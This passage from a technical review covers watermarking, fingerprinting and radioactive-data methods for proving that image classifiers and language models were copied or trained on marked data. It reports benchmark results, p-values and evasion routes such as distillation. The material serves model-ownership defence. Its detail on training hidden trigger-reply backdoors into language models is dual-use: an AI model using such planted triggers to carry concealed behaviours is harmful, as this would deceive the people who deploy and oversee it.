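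The original paper describes this watermark as harmless, and a recent comparison also found no drop in average accuracy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, tested Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on five language tasks. Its average accuracy was 33.2% unmarked, 35.6% with Instructional Fingerprinting and 33.8% with *Chain & Hash*. Memorising secret replies can't have made the model better at logic problems, so the gains probably come from chance or from side effects of the extra training. If these can raise the average by 2.4 points, they could also hide a real loss of a point or two.

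Users who know nothing about the watermark may also set it off, a problem that benchmarks can miss. Xu, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which 3% of ordinary prompts set off Instructional Fingerprinting, and up to 10% set off *Chain & Hash*. They designed their own watermark to require both a particular style, such as Shakespearean prose, and particular wording in the prompt, and trained the model to answer normally when only one is present. Only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts produced the secret reply, and the average score was 33.8% or 34.0%, depending on the style.

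### Choosing replies that the model finds plausible

An owner may want far more than ten pairs. Each test can reveal the prompts to the host, so *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) treats every pair as usable only once. An owner who gives copies to many customers may also want different pairs in each copy.

Natural questions are hard for a host to filter, but teaching a model random replies to them damages it a lot, because it has to learn to give a very high probability to a word it previously gave a very low one. Nasery and colleagues instead choose replies that are unusual but sensible. For example, a model normally answers "German" when asked for the official language of Germany, and the owner might teach it to answer "Deutsch".

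In the Perinucleus method, a language model first writes a natural prompt of 16 tokens (words or word fragments). The owner ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones that together account for 80%, and picks one of the next three at random as the reply. The chosen replies had an average probability of 1.4% before training. To limit damage to the model as it learns these prompt-reply pairs, the owner mixes text written by the original model into the training data. After every training step, the owner also averages the new weights with the original ones, with the original ones counting for 75%.

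To check a suspect, the owner sends the prompts and counts how often the model's likeliest next token is the chosen one. Plausible replies make lucky matches more common. An unrelated model may find the same three candidates likely, but it can't know which one the owner picked, so it matches at most a third of the time on average. With only eight pairs, even a perfect score could be luck as often as once in 6,561 tests. For M pairs and a choice among k candidates, the probability that an unrelated model gets more than m matches is at most

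exp( −(2/M) · (m − M/k)² ).

With 1,024 pairs and three candidates, about 430 matches are enough to bring this below one in a million.

Nasery and colleagues put 1,024 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B and compared four versions on a standard set of tasks. With random replies to natural prompts, the average score was 43.5 without the protective measures during training and 55.8 with them. With Perinucleus replies, the scores were 58.0 and 61.1. The choice of replies and training method therefore made a difference of more than 17 points for the same number of pairs. But the protective measures also reduced the share of Perinucleus pairs that survived further training from 97% to 77%.

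### A statistical signal confined to one subject

Gloaguen and colleagues replace the list of replies with a faint text watermark in everything the model writes in one domain, French. Before each new token, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the watermark makes green tokens slightly more likely. A reader won't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

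A text watermark normally runs as a separate program when the model generates text, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out. To prevent this, the owner trains the watermark into the weights. The owner keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to imitate it with the watermark program on for French text and off for all other text. On the other text, the training also penalises any token that becomes more likely than before.

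For the check, the owner asks the suspect service 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers together and calculates

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n),

where n is the number of tokens, g is the share that is green, and γ (gamma) is the share expected without a watermark. The published version also corrects for variance and ignores repeated text. Suppose γ is 50% and the suspect's share is 51%. In one answer of 200 tokens, z is about 0.3, which means nothing. In 100,000 tokens it is about 6.3, and the probability of that happening by luck is less than one in a billion. The test detected the watermark in all three models that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, and in none of the unmarked originals.

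Average scores on eight benchmarks hardly changed. They stayed at 42% for Llama-3.2-1B and 58% for Qwen2.5-3B, and fell from 63% to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on the French benchmark fell for all three models, by 3, 2 and 1 points, so French speakers lose more accuracy than other users. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that some users may get worse results. An owner could choose a subject that fewer customers care about.

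The largest drop was in programming, where the smallest model's score fell from 37% to 31%. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the general fragility of small models under further training, not to their method. That distinction matters little to an owner, because adding the watermark requires further training. But some of the drop could be chance, since the programming test has only 164 problems and six points is about ten of them.

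### Why published losses differ so much

Published changes in accuracy for image classifiers range from a small gain to a loss of more than three points. Each row of the table lists the accuracy of the comparison model first, then that of the protected model. Yang and colleagues ran the retest.

| Watermark | Task and network | Compared with | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 abstract pictures | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | unmarked model | 93.42 → 93.81 |
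| 100 abstract pictures | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | unmarked model | 74.01 → 73.67 |
| 100 abstract pictures | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | unmarked model | 66.64 → 66.51 |
| Abstract pictures, retest | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | unmarked model | 89.79 → 88.53 |
| Abstract pictures, retest | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | unmarked model | 66.09 → 65.19 |
| Abstract pictures, retest | traffic signs, ResNet-18 | unmarked model | 95.59 → 93.23 |
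| DAWN, 109 triggers per customer | digits, small network | same model without DAWN | 99.1 → 98.7 |
| DAWN, 109 triggers per customer | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | same model without DAWN | 94.7 → 94.6 |
| Entangled | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ordinary backdoor watermark | 85.82 → 85.41 |
| Entangled | clothing, ResNet-18 | ordinary backdoor watermark | 91.64 → 88.33 |

Reported accuracy losses vary partly because papers use different baselines. Jia and colleagues report an average loss of 0.81 points for entangled watermarks, measured against models that already had an ordinary backdoor watermark. For an owner whose model has no watermark, the total loss is that figure plus the loss from an ordinary watermark.

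The 0.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 is presumably due to chance. Jia and colleagues found a 0.41-point loss on their own CIFAR-10 models, but they give a margin of about one point either way, so the loss could also be due to chance.

The retest looks more worrying for owners. Yang and colleagues compared seven watermarks, including their own, on four sets of pictures, and the watermarked model was less accurate than the unmarked one in all 28 cases, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. These results aren't independent, because all seven watermarks share one unmarked score on each set. If an unmarked model happened to turn out well, all seven would look harmful. But that would have to happen on all four sets to produce this pattern without any real loss, so it seems safer to assume a loss of a point or two than none.

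The kind of trigger also affects accuracy. Wrong labels on abstract pictures mostly don't conflict with what the model has to learn, unlike wrong labels on ordinary ones. In the retest, a watermark made from slightly altered ordinary pictures with random labels reduced accuracy more than one made from abstract pictures on three of the four sets. Nasery and colleagues found the same with text, where random strings as prompts damaged the model least. But these are also the easiest triggers for a thief to notice.

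The loss grows with the number of triggers, but how fast depends on the design. With DAWN, doubling the number of triggers doubles the number of wrong answers. With random replies to natural prompts, Llama-3.1-8B lost little up to 256 prompt-reply pairs and then deteriorated sharply. With Perinucleus replies, Nasery and colleagues reached 24,576 pairs without a significant drop.

Szyller and colleagues tested larger trigger sets by training image classifiers on ordinary pictures, 250 of which had wrong labels. A ResNet-34 with 21 million weights reached at most 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.7% when all the labels were correct. A digit classifier with only 62,346 weights reached just 11% accuracy at first. After a small change to the training that discouraged large weights, it learned 97% of the wrong labels and classified 96% of new digits correctly, compared with 98.6% when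 trained without wrong labels. Even a very small network can therefore learn nearly all of 250 triggers, but the owner may have to adjust the training, and this network still lost more than two percentage points of accuracy.

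## Marking the training data: radioactive data

Unlike the owner of a watermarked model, a photographer whose pictures end up in someone else's training set cannot train the model or alter its answers, and can only change the pictures before publishing them. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) shows how to change them so that a model trained on the pictures carries a measurable trace.

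### Moving pictures along a secret direction

In an image classifier, the layers before the last one turn a picture x into a list of numbers called its features, φ(x). ResNet-18 produces 512 features, and its last layer has 512 weights for each class. To score a class, the last layer multiplies each feature by the matching weight and adds up the products. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. The features and each class's weights define directions in a 512-dimensional space, and a class scores highly when the features point roughly the same way as its weights.

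The owner draws a random direction u for each class and keeps it secret. Using a classifier of their own, the marking network, the owner then adjusts the pixels of some pictures so that their features move along the direction for their class. For each picture, the owner minimises

−(φ(x̃) − φ(x)) · u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖,

where x̃ is the altered picture. The first term rewards movement along u, and the other two keep the picture and its features close to the originals. A cap on the change to each pixel keeps the mark invisible to the eye. The labels stay correct, so a developer who looks for labelling errors will find nothing.

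When someone trains a model on the published pictures, each picture of a cat moves the "cat" weights towards its own features. Those features vary from picture to picture, but the marked pictures all share a small shift along u. These shifts add up, so the trained weights point slightly more towards u.

### Looking for the direction in the weights

The white-box test measures the cosine similarity between a class's weights and its secret direction u, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because the owner drew u at random, the weights of a model trained without the marked pictures are unrelated to it. With d features, the cosine then has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and its square follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2, which gives an exact p-value. For 512 features, a cosine of 0.2 or more would occur by chance two or three times in a million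 tests.

The judge combines the classes by Fisher's method, which compares

−2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_C)

with a chi-squared distribution with 2C degrees of freedom, where C is the number of classes. This lets weak evidence accumulate. If every class had a p-value of 0.3, the combined p-value would be 0.24 for 10 classes, 0.03 for 100 and less than one in a billion for 1,000.

The features of the suspect's network don't correspond one to one with those of the marking network. The judge therefore runs ordinary pictures through both networks, fits a linear map between the two sets of features, and uses it to translate the suspect's weights before comparing them with u.

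*Radioactive data* reports these results for ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes:

| Share of pictures marked | p-value | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 70,000 | −0.1 |
| 2% | 2 × 10^−13 | −0.7 |
| 5% | 2 × 10^−49 | −0.3 |
| 10% | below 10^−150 | −0.5 |

The unmarked model was 69.6% accurate, and repeated runs varied by about 0.1 points, so most of these losses are probably real. But they don't grow steadily with the share of data marked, so these results aren't enough to conclude that marking 2% lowers accuracy more than marking 10%.

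The marks could also be detected in networks of other designs. With 1% of the training pictures marked, the p-value ranged from about 10^−7 for ResNet-50 to 0.007 for VGG-16. But 1% was too little when the developer trained on a fixed central crop of each picture instead of random crops. That percentage is also of everything the developer trained on. For ImageNet, 1% is nearly 13,000 pictures, more than most photographers would contribute.

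### Comparing losses when the weights are hidden

With black-box access, the owner sends the suspect model each marked picture and its clean original, and compares the losses. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct class, so the model has to return probabilities. If the average loss is lower on the marked versions, the suspect model was probably trained on them.

On ImageNet, the black-box test worked only when about 20% of the pictures were marked. The conference version of *Radioactive data* acknowledges that this test has no rigorous p-value. An owner can get one by training a student model on the suspect model's outputs and running the white-box test on the student, but this takes a great many queries.

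In *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, Tekgul and Asokan (2022) tried both tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and parts of CIFAR-100. The table shows their results with 10% of the pictures marked. The last column is the loss on clean pictures minus the loss on marked ones, so a positive number counts as detection.

| Pictures and classes | Accuracy, unmarked → marked (%) | White-box p-value | White-box p-value, map fitted on marked pictures | Black-box gap |
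|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in 10 | 87.27 → 86.81 | 0.002 | 3 × 10^−10 | 0.171 |
| 5,000 in 10 | 85.17 → 86.97 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.022 |
| 15,000 in 30 | 76.70 → 76.51 | 0.39 | 0.0006 | 0.048 |
| 25,000 in 50 | 69.83 → 65.64 | 0.02 | 5 × 10^−22 | 0.077 |
| 50,000 in 100 | 61.84 → 61.62 | 0.00001 | 8 × 10^−73 | 0.277 |

Tekgul and Asokan conclude that the white-box test is less effective with 30 or fewer classes, or with 500 or fewer pictures per class. This rule is too strict, because the test succeeded on the collections with 50 and 100 classes, which have 500 pictures per class, and on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The test failed when both numbers were low. The total number of pictures may be a better guide, but the evidence comes from only five collections.

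The test is weaker with fewer classes partly because Fisher's method has fewer p-values to combine. With 500 pictures per class and 10% marked, only 50 pictures pull each class's weights towards u. The map between the two networks is probably a problem too, because for the smallest collection the judge must estimate its roughly 262,000 entries from 1,000 test pictures. Fitting the map on the marked pictures instead, as Tekgul and Asokan suggest, made the test work for 30 classes and strengthened it for every larger collection. The p-value is then no longer exact, because the map depends on the secret directions, but three unmarked models still got unremarkable p-values, between 0.14 and 0.54.

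The black-box test detected all ten marked models, five with 10% of the pictures marked and five with 20%. Unlike the test with more access, which did worse, it doesn't require the weights to lean towards u. Networks partly memorise their training pictures, including those in small collections, so a model trained on the marked version of a picture will tend to do better on that version than on the original.

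The same effect weakens the evidence against false positives. All eight unmarked models had negative gaps, as they should, but they had trained on the clean originals, so memorisation favoured the clean versions. A truly independent model has seen neither version, so its gap might be close to zero, and the smallest gap that counted as detection was only 0.022. A judge should run the test on some independent models before relying on it.

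The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Tekgul and Asokan accept any loss below five points. The largest loss was 4.2 points, which most owners would find unacceptable. But accuracy on the smallest collection rose by 1.8 points after marking, so chance differences between runs may be nearly as large as the losses.

### Used data or a stolen model?

A trace shows that the marked pictures influenced the suspect model. It doesn't show that the model's developer lacked permission to use the pictures, or that they copied a model. If an owner licenses the pictures to ten companies, all ten companies' models may carry the trace.

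The trace can support a claim of model theft if the owner never releases the marked data and offers customers only the model, because the trace could then have reached the suspect model only through a leak of the data or from the owner's model. It can help prove extraction only if it passes from the owner's model to a copy trained on that model's answers.

The mark often carries over to a copy trained on the marked model's outputs. Sablayrolles and colleagues distilled models trained on ImageNet, and the white-box test on the distilled model gave a p-value of 0.0009 when 2% of the pictures were marked and about 10^−34 when 10% were. Tekgul and Asokan used the Knockoff attack to copy their ten marked models. The white-box test with the map fitted on marked pictures gave p-values below 0.05 for eight copies, and the black-box gap was positive for eight.

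However, the trace was much weaker in these copies. For 100 classes with 10% marked, the p-value rose from 8 × 10^−73 to 5 × 10^−9. For 30 classes it was 0.03 to 0.04, too high for an owner who tests several suspects. Tekgul and Asokan attribute the two black-box failures to the copies' low accuracy, but another copy lost just as much accuracy and passed the test. Its original was trained with 20% of the pictures marked instead of 10%, so the share marked probably matters too.

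The owner of a licensed dataset has the opposite problem, because a company that extracts a licensed customer's model may pick up the trace without seeing the dataset. The test can't distinguish this from direct use, so the owner would need other evidence, such as download or traffic records. Tekgul and Asokan left open whether the trace survives adversarial training. The black-box test also shows some of the marked pictures to the suspect.

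### Data taggants: a black-box test with a p-value

*Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) replaces the comparison of losses with a test based on matching labels. The owner creates secret keys, which are pictures of random noise, each assigned a random class. The owner then alters some ordinary pictures from each key's class so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the key itself, which the suspect never receives.

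To do this, the owner adjusts the pixels of the ordinary pictures until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the key's. The gradient is the list of weight changes that would most quickly reduce a network's error on a picture. As with radioactive data, every label stays correct.

In a dispute, the judge sends the keys to the suspect model and counts how often the assigned class is among its ten most likely answers. With 1,000 classes, an independent model has a 1% chance of matching each key. When Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet, about 1,300 pictures, the resulting models matched 87.5% of ten keys on average. By the binomial test, the probability that an independent model would match nine of ten is about 10^−17. Accuracy was 64.2% with and without the marks. The judge needs the list of ten answers because the single most likely answer matched only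 one key in ten.

The owner generates 20 keys and keeps the ten most promising, so the keys' labels are not perfectly random. Even if a cautious judge counted the ten discarded keys as failures, nine matches out of 20 would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tests.

A more serious limitation is that the owner has to guess how the suspect will train. The 87.5% result is for an owner and suspect who use the same network design and the same random alterations of training pictures. When one used a ResNet and the other a vision transformer, and the alterations also differed, the suspect's model matched only about one key in ten. An independent model would match at least one key in about 10% of tests. Bouaziz and colleagues also leave open what happens when the suspect mixes the marked dataset with other data, as most developers do.

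Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Unshaken by Weak Embedding* (2026), try to get a stronger signal from a small share of the data. One version of their method relabels the marked examples in fixed proportions, such as 60% class A and 20% each for B and C, and the judge checks whether the suspect model's answers show the same proportions. With 1% of the data marked, the average success rate over nine image and text datasets was 89.4%. This relabeling leaves some training examples with wrong labels, which a careful buyer might notice.

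### Text watermarks that pass to the next model

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model trained on text with a green-list watermark picks up some of the preference for green tokens. An owner who already watermarks a model's answers therefore gets radioactive data without extra work.

"Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive" describes an experiment in which Llama-2-chat-7B wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, and the older Llama-1-7B was trained on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text. Counting green tokens, the ones the watermark favors, in the new model's writing was not enough to detect the watermark. The list of green tokens changes with the two preceding tokens, so the model could have learned a preference only after pairs it had met in watermarked text. If the weights are available, the owner can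 feed watermarked text to the suspect model and check which token it predicts at each position. With black-box access, the owner prompts the model with similar instructions and scores only tokens that follow pairs common in the watermarked text.

Detection also depends on whether the owner kept a record of the answers the suspect collected. The table shows how much of the suspect's training text had to be watermarked and the p-value the test then reached.

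| Access to the suspect model | Owner kept the answers | Owner has no record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1%, below 10^−30 | 5%, below 10^−5 |
| Text output only | 1%, below 10^−10 | 10%, about 10^−5 |

Keeping the answers therefore makes the test far more sensitive. The black-box test takes about 10,000 queries.

The judge must leave out tokens that the suspect model could have copied from the prompt, because copying from a watermarked prompt produces green tokens. Without this precaution, the black-box test gave a model that had never trained on watermarked text an average p-value below 10^−30, a false positive. With it, such models averaged 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The detection test in *TextSeal* (2026), a watermark designed to reveal distillation, also leaves out these tokens.

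Training on watermarked text did little harm to the models, which were weak by today's standards. Their average score on four benchmarks was 15.8% with ordinary text and 15.7% with fully watermarked text. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 33.6% to 31.0% with fully watermarked text but rose to 34.7% when only 5% of the text was watermarked, so the fall may be due to chance.

Later work has found the trace in newer models. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct entirely on text from two watermarked models. The ordinary watermark test flagged 79% and 81% of the students' texts, compared with about 1.4% for students of unmarked models. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a mark can pass to a student that receives only numerical scores for its own answers, not the teacher's text. This matters because a company can use a rival's model to grade answers as well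 as write them.

*Radioactive Feedback* cites an August 2026 Anthropic post on how Claude's text watermark works. If the disputed Claude answers carried a watermark, Anthropic could look for traces of it in any accused company's model whose weights are public, and outsiders with the key could repeat the test. No one seems to have published the result of such a test.

### How radioactive data compares with other marks

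*DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 ways of marking image datasets, ten of them for classifiers. The table shows five of the classifier methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The first number in each cell is the percentage of test samples that revealed the mark, at a threshold where 5% would do so by chance. The second is the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Method | 10% marked | 1% marked | 0.1% marked |
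|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactive data | 100 / 9.2 | 23 / 0.3 | 10 / 0.3 |
| DYTMark (trigger on altered pictures, correct labels) | 100 / 9.3 | 92 / 0.2 | 87 / −0.1 |
| DVBW (pattern blended into pictures) | 93 / 0.6 | 92 / 0.2 | 92 / 0.2 |
| UBWP (trigger with random wrong labels) | 94 / 1.6 | 92 / 0.8 | 7 / 0.5 |
| Sleeper Agent (hidden trigger, correct labels) | 27 / 9.7 | 69 / 0.1 | 15 / 0.1 |

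A rate of 23% is weak evidence from one sample but can be convincing over many. Radioactive data passed verification in all five runs when 1% of the training data was marked, but in none when 0.1% was. Only DYTMark, DVBW and Sleeper Agent still worked at 0.1%.

The 9.2-point loss is much larger than the half point that Tekgul and Asokan found on CIFAR-10 with the same share of the data marked, probably because the marks were distributed differently. Tekgul and Asokan marked a tenth of each class, whereas Ren and colleagues describe a setting in which most of one class's pictures carry the mark. A model that fails on one class out of ten loses about ten points of accuracy, so an owner should spread the marks over many classes.

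Ren and colleagues also tested what happens when a second distributor adds a different mark to the same dataset. With 1% of the data marked, radioactive data had a detection rate of 23% on its own, 14% to 29% when another mark was added after it, and 20% to 25% when it was added second. Other methods were affected more. For example, adding Sleeper Agent reduced DVBW's detection rate from over 90% to 6%, which is about chance level.

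Several owners may also use the same method on different parts of one training set. With five such owners, UBWP wrongly detected the mark of a sixth, whose data was not used in training, in 85% of samples. Radioactive data made this error in 0.1% of samples, but its detection rate for the five real owners was only 14%.

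## Fingerprinting a model without changing it

An owner who has already released an unmarked model can still fingerprint it without losing any accuracy. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, consider this a major advantage because they regard even a 1% loss of accuracy as intolerable in fields such as health care and finance. The drawback is that the owner hasn't planted a trait for the judge to look for, and has to find one that copies keep and independent models lack.

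### Pictures near the decision boundary

An image classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs on which its two highest class scores tie. Two classifiers built separately may agree on nearly every ordinary photograph but have different boundaries, so how they classify pictures near those boundaries can help tell them apart.

IPGuard starts from a picture that the owner's model puts in class i, picks another class j, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

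max(0, Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + max(0, Zₜ − Zᵢ),

where Z is the model's score for a class and t is the highest-scoring of the remaining classes. The sum reaches zero once class j leads class i by at least k and no other class beats i. The owner makes 100 of these pictures, records the model's labels, and later counts how many of them the suspect model repeats.

Choosing k is the hard part. Suppose the owner's model scores a picture 5.1 for "dog" and 5.0 for "cat". A little further training of a stolen copy could reverse that order, and the copy would then fail to match. If the scores are 9 and 5, the copy will probably still answer "dog", but an independent model is also more likely to answer "dog".

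Cao and colleagues found that IPGuard could distinguish 39 modified copies from 170 independent models across three picture collections. They made the copies by further training, partly retraining or pruning the owner's model, so every copy began with the owner's weights. Extracted copies are instead new models trained on the answers of the owner's model. When Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) tested such copies in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, the copies matched the owner's model on 17.6% of IPGuard's pictures. Independent models matched it on 16.3%, so the fingerprint was nearly useless against extraction.

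### Mistakes that only copies inherit

To find better pictures, Lukas and colleagues looked for adversarial examples that fool the owner's model and its extracted copies but not independent models. They call these examples conferrable. Such examples should exist because an extracted copy learns from the owner's model, including its mistakes, while an independent model learns from correct labels.

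To find them, the owner trains 18 extracted copies and 18 independent models, and scores each candidate picture by

(share of copies that give the owner's wrong label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it).

A picture that fools 17 of 18 copies and 4 of 18 independent models scores 0.94 × 0.78, or about 0.73. The owner optimises the pixels to raise this score and keeps only pictures that reach 0.95, which here requires fooling every copy and no independent model.

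The pictures scored nearly perfectly on the 36 models the owner had used to make them, but averaged at most 0.49 on new ones. Fingerprints that survived better in copies were also still less unique. Going from the smallest to the largest permitted change to the pixels raised the share of labels that new copies matched from 85% to 98%, but raised it from 42% to 75% for independent models.

Guessing among ten classes would give only 10%. Independent models score much higher because these mistakes follow a pattern. If one model misclassifies a picture of a cat as a dog, others usually do too. Lukas and colleagues therefore based their threshold on real models instead of the binomial test.

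They summarise their results by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stolen model scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen independent one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their fingerprint reached 1.0 on extracted copies, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. However, they tested at most ten independent models, and a method that wrongly flags 26% of independent models would have a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of ten. On average, well-trained copies matched about 30 percentage points more of the labels than independent models did. The fingerprint failed when the thief used adversarial training to make the copy, which then matched only 15% of the labels.

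### Setting the distance by calculation

Owners have mostly chosen the distance to the boundary by trial and error. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, try to calculate it. Their method, AnaFP, finds the smallest change that makes the owner's model switch to another label, then multiplies that change by a stretch factor τ (tau). They derive a lower limit, so that copies keep the new label, and an upper limit, so that independent models keep the original one:

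1 + 2s/(c·d) < τ < m/(2·L·d).

Here d is the size of the smallest change, s is the most a thief's modifications shift any class score, and c measures how steeply the scores change at the boundary. For independent models, m is the correct class's smallest lead on the original picture, and L is the fastest their scores can change as the picture changes. If d = 0.5, s = 0.5, c = 4, m = 6 and L = 2, then τ must lie between 1.5 and 3, and the owner would take a value in the middle.

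The owner can't examine every possible stolen or independent model, so AnaFP estimates these quantities from six of each. When Yang, Geng and colleagues estimated m and L cautiously, leaving out only the most extreme fifth of the values, no picture satisfied both limits. When they set both to the median, they got 56 usable pictures and an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10. But a median ignores half of the sampled values, so the limits no longer guarantee anything about the worst case, and the formula is better understood as a sensible way to choose pictures.

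AnaFP worked well on modified copies, with an AUC of 1.000 after pruning and 0.979 after further training. For distilled copies, the AUC fell to 0.756, and to 0.689 when the thief pruned the model first. AnaFP still did better than the six older methods it was compared with. IPGuard, for example, scored 0.559 on distilled copies. The comparison did not include conferrable examples, so it doesn't show whether AnaFP improves on them against extraction.

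*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, combines several pictures into one fingerprint. Each picture is placed near the point where all the class boundaries meet. With ten classes, the owner might aim for a probability of 30% for the chosen class and about 8% for each of the others. The chosen class then leads by about 22 points, while a picture near a single boundary might split 51% to 49%. The owner makes several slightly different versions of each picture, each with its own target label, and the judge checks how many of those labels the suspect model reproduces.

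Each group of pictures gets its own threshold, set closer to the average match rate of whichever kind of model, stolen or independent, varies less. If stolen models match an average of 80% of a group with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models match an average of 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold is 40%. Geng, Yang and colleagues report that this improves both survival and uniqueness over earlier methods. The thresholds still depend on which modifications the owner included among the sample models.

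All these fingerprints require the suspect model to have the same classes as the original. A thief can break this requirement by replacing the last layers of a classifier so that it outlines objects instead of naming them. For such cases, *UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing which kinds of object the two models detect.

Image generators need a different approach because they don't output classes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Copyright Protection via Intrinsic Model Fingerprinting*, hide a 48-bit message in a picture, run the owner's generator backwards to find the random noise that would produce that picture, and refine the noise until the message can be read clearly from the generator's picture. An unrelated generator should turn the same noise into a different picture, in which about half the bits match by chance. The judge doesn't need access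 to the weights, but the suspect's service must let customers supply the starting noise, and many services accept only a text prompt.

### Weights, activations and answers in language models

With white-box access, the judge can compare the weights of two language models directly. One method, called PDF in *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures how widely the weights in each layer's attention matrices spread around their average. Attention is the part of the model that relates each token to the others. The measurements from the first layer to the last form a curve for each model, and PDF calculates the correlation between the two curves. HuRef multiplies certain weight matrices together so that simple disguises, such as reordering the rows, cancel out, and then compares the products.

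Other methods run the model. REEF feeds the same texts to both models and records their activations, the numbers each layer produces. It then checks whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other, which works even if the layers have different sizes. A gradient method compares how each model's weights would change given the same inputs. The judge needs the suspect's weights for this too.

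Black-box methods need only the suspect model's answers. LLMmap and MET send the same prompts to both models and compare the replies. SEF, a simple baseline by Shao, Li and colleagues, turns each model's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the averages. TRAP works more like a trigger set. The owner uses their own model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes it give a chosen answer, such as a particular number, then checks whether the suspect gives the same answer. Unlike a watermark, this doesn't require training the model to respond that way.

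### LeaFBench: 149 models from seven families

Shao, Li and colleagues compared eight methods on a benchmark called LeaFBench. They started with seven foundation models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama series, each with 1.1 to 14 billion weights. Adding versions modified with 13 common techniques brought the total to 149 models. Six of the techniques change the weights, including further training, merging and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Others change only how the model runs, for instance by adding standing instructions or letting it look up documents. They tested whether each of the 149 models derived from each of 13 source models, which gave 1,937 pairs.

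| Method | What it compares | Access to the suspect | AUC | Derived models found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | spread of attention weights | weights | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuRef | products of weight matrices | weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | activations | weights | 0.896 | 63% |
| Gradient | gradients | weights | 0.798 | 37% |
| MET | distribution of answers | answers | 0.654 | 36% |
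| SEF | average meaning of answers | answers | 0.581 | 28% |
| LLMmap | features of answers | answers | 0.632 | 25% |
| TRAP | replies to optimised prompts | answers | 0.712 | 23% |

TRAP has the highest AUC of the black-box methods but finds the fewest derived models at 1% false positives. A judge should give more weight to the last column than to the AUC, which covers all thresholds, including ones far too loose for an accusation. Accuracy is also misleading because only about 14% of the pairs came from the same family. A test that labelled every pair "independent" would be right about 86% of the time, more often than LLMmap (84%) or TRAP (82%).

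At a 1% false-positive rate, TRAP would flag about 63 derived pairs and about 17 independent ones. About one in five flagged pairs would be a false positive, even though derived models are much more common in this benchmark than on a hosting site.

Changing the weights hurt the black-box methods most. After ordinary further training, their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.62, little better than guessing. With techniques that leave the weights alone, their AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. Some of this difference may come from the benchmark's design, because Shao, Li and colleagues applied those techniques only to models already trained to follow instructions, which answer more predictably and are easier to recognise. On Qwen2.5-7B, TRAP scored 0.84 when the source was the instruction-following version and 0.55 when it was the original.

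Further training was also the hardest modification for PDF, but it lowered PDF's AUC only to 0.981. REEF's AUC dropped to about 0.84 or 0.85 after further training, quantization or distillation. PDF and HuRef sorted the models perfectly for every source model except TinyLlama, the smallest of the 13.

These white-box results are less conclusive than 1,937 pairs would suggest. Of the 149 models, 84 differ from another model only in how they run, so they are duplicates in a test of the weights. The independent pairs all come from seven original training runs, which can be paired in only 21 ways, so it is hard to establish a false-positive rate of 1%.

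Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got weaker results for the same methods in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*. At a looser limit of 3% false positives, PDF found 83% to 92% of derived models, depending on the source. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on separate models, as a judge would have to, PDF was right in 70% to 90% of cases and HuRef in 73% to 89%.

Yang, Liang and colleagues' own black-box method, TOPF, did better than the older ones. The judge sends the suspect about 20 ordinary prompts. The owner feeds the answers into their own model and three public reference models, and records the probability each model assigns to each successive token. If the suspect derives from the owner's model, these probabilities should resemble the ones the owner's model assigns to its own answers. A small neural network, trained on answers from the owner's and reference models,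 makes the comparison. At a 3% false-positive rate, TOPF found 87% to 93% of the models derived from each of four source models and all of those derived from a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B. It found only 54% of those derived from the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, where TRAP found 74%. Further training and merging weakened the signal. They recommend using TOPF as supporting evidence, not definitive proof.

### What "derived" leaves out

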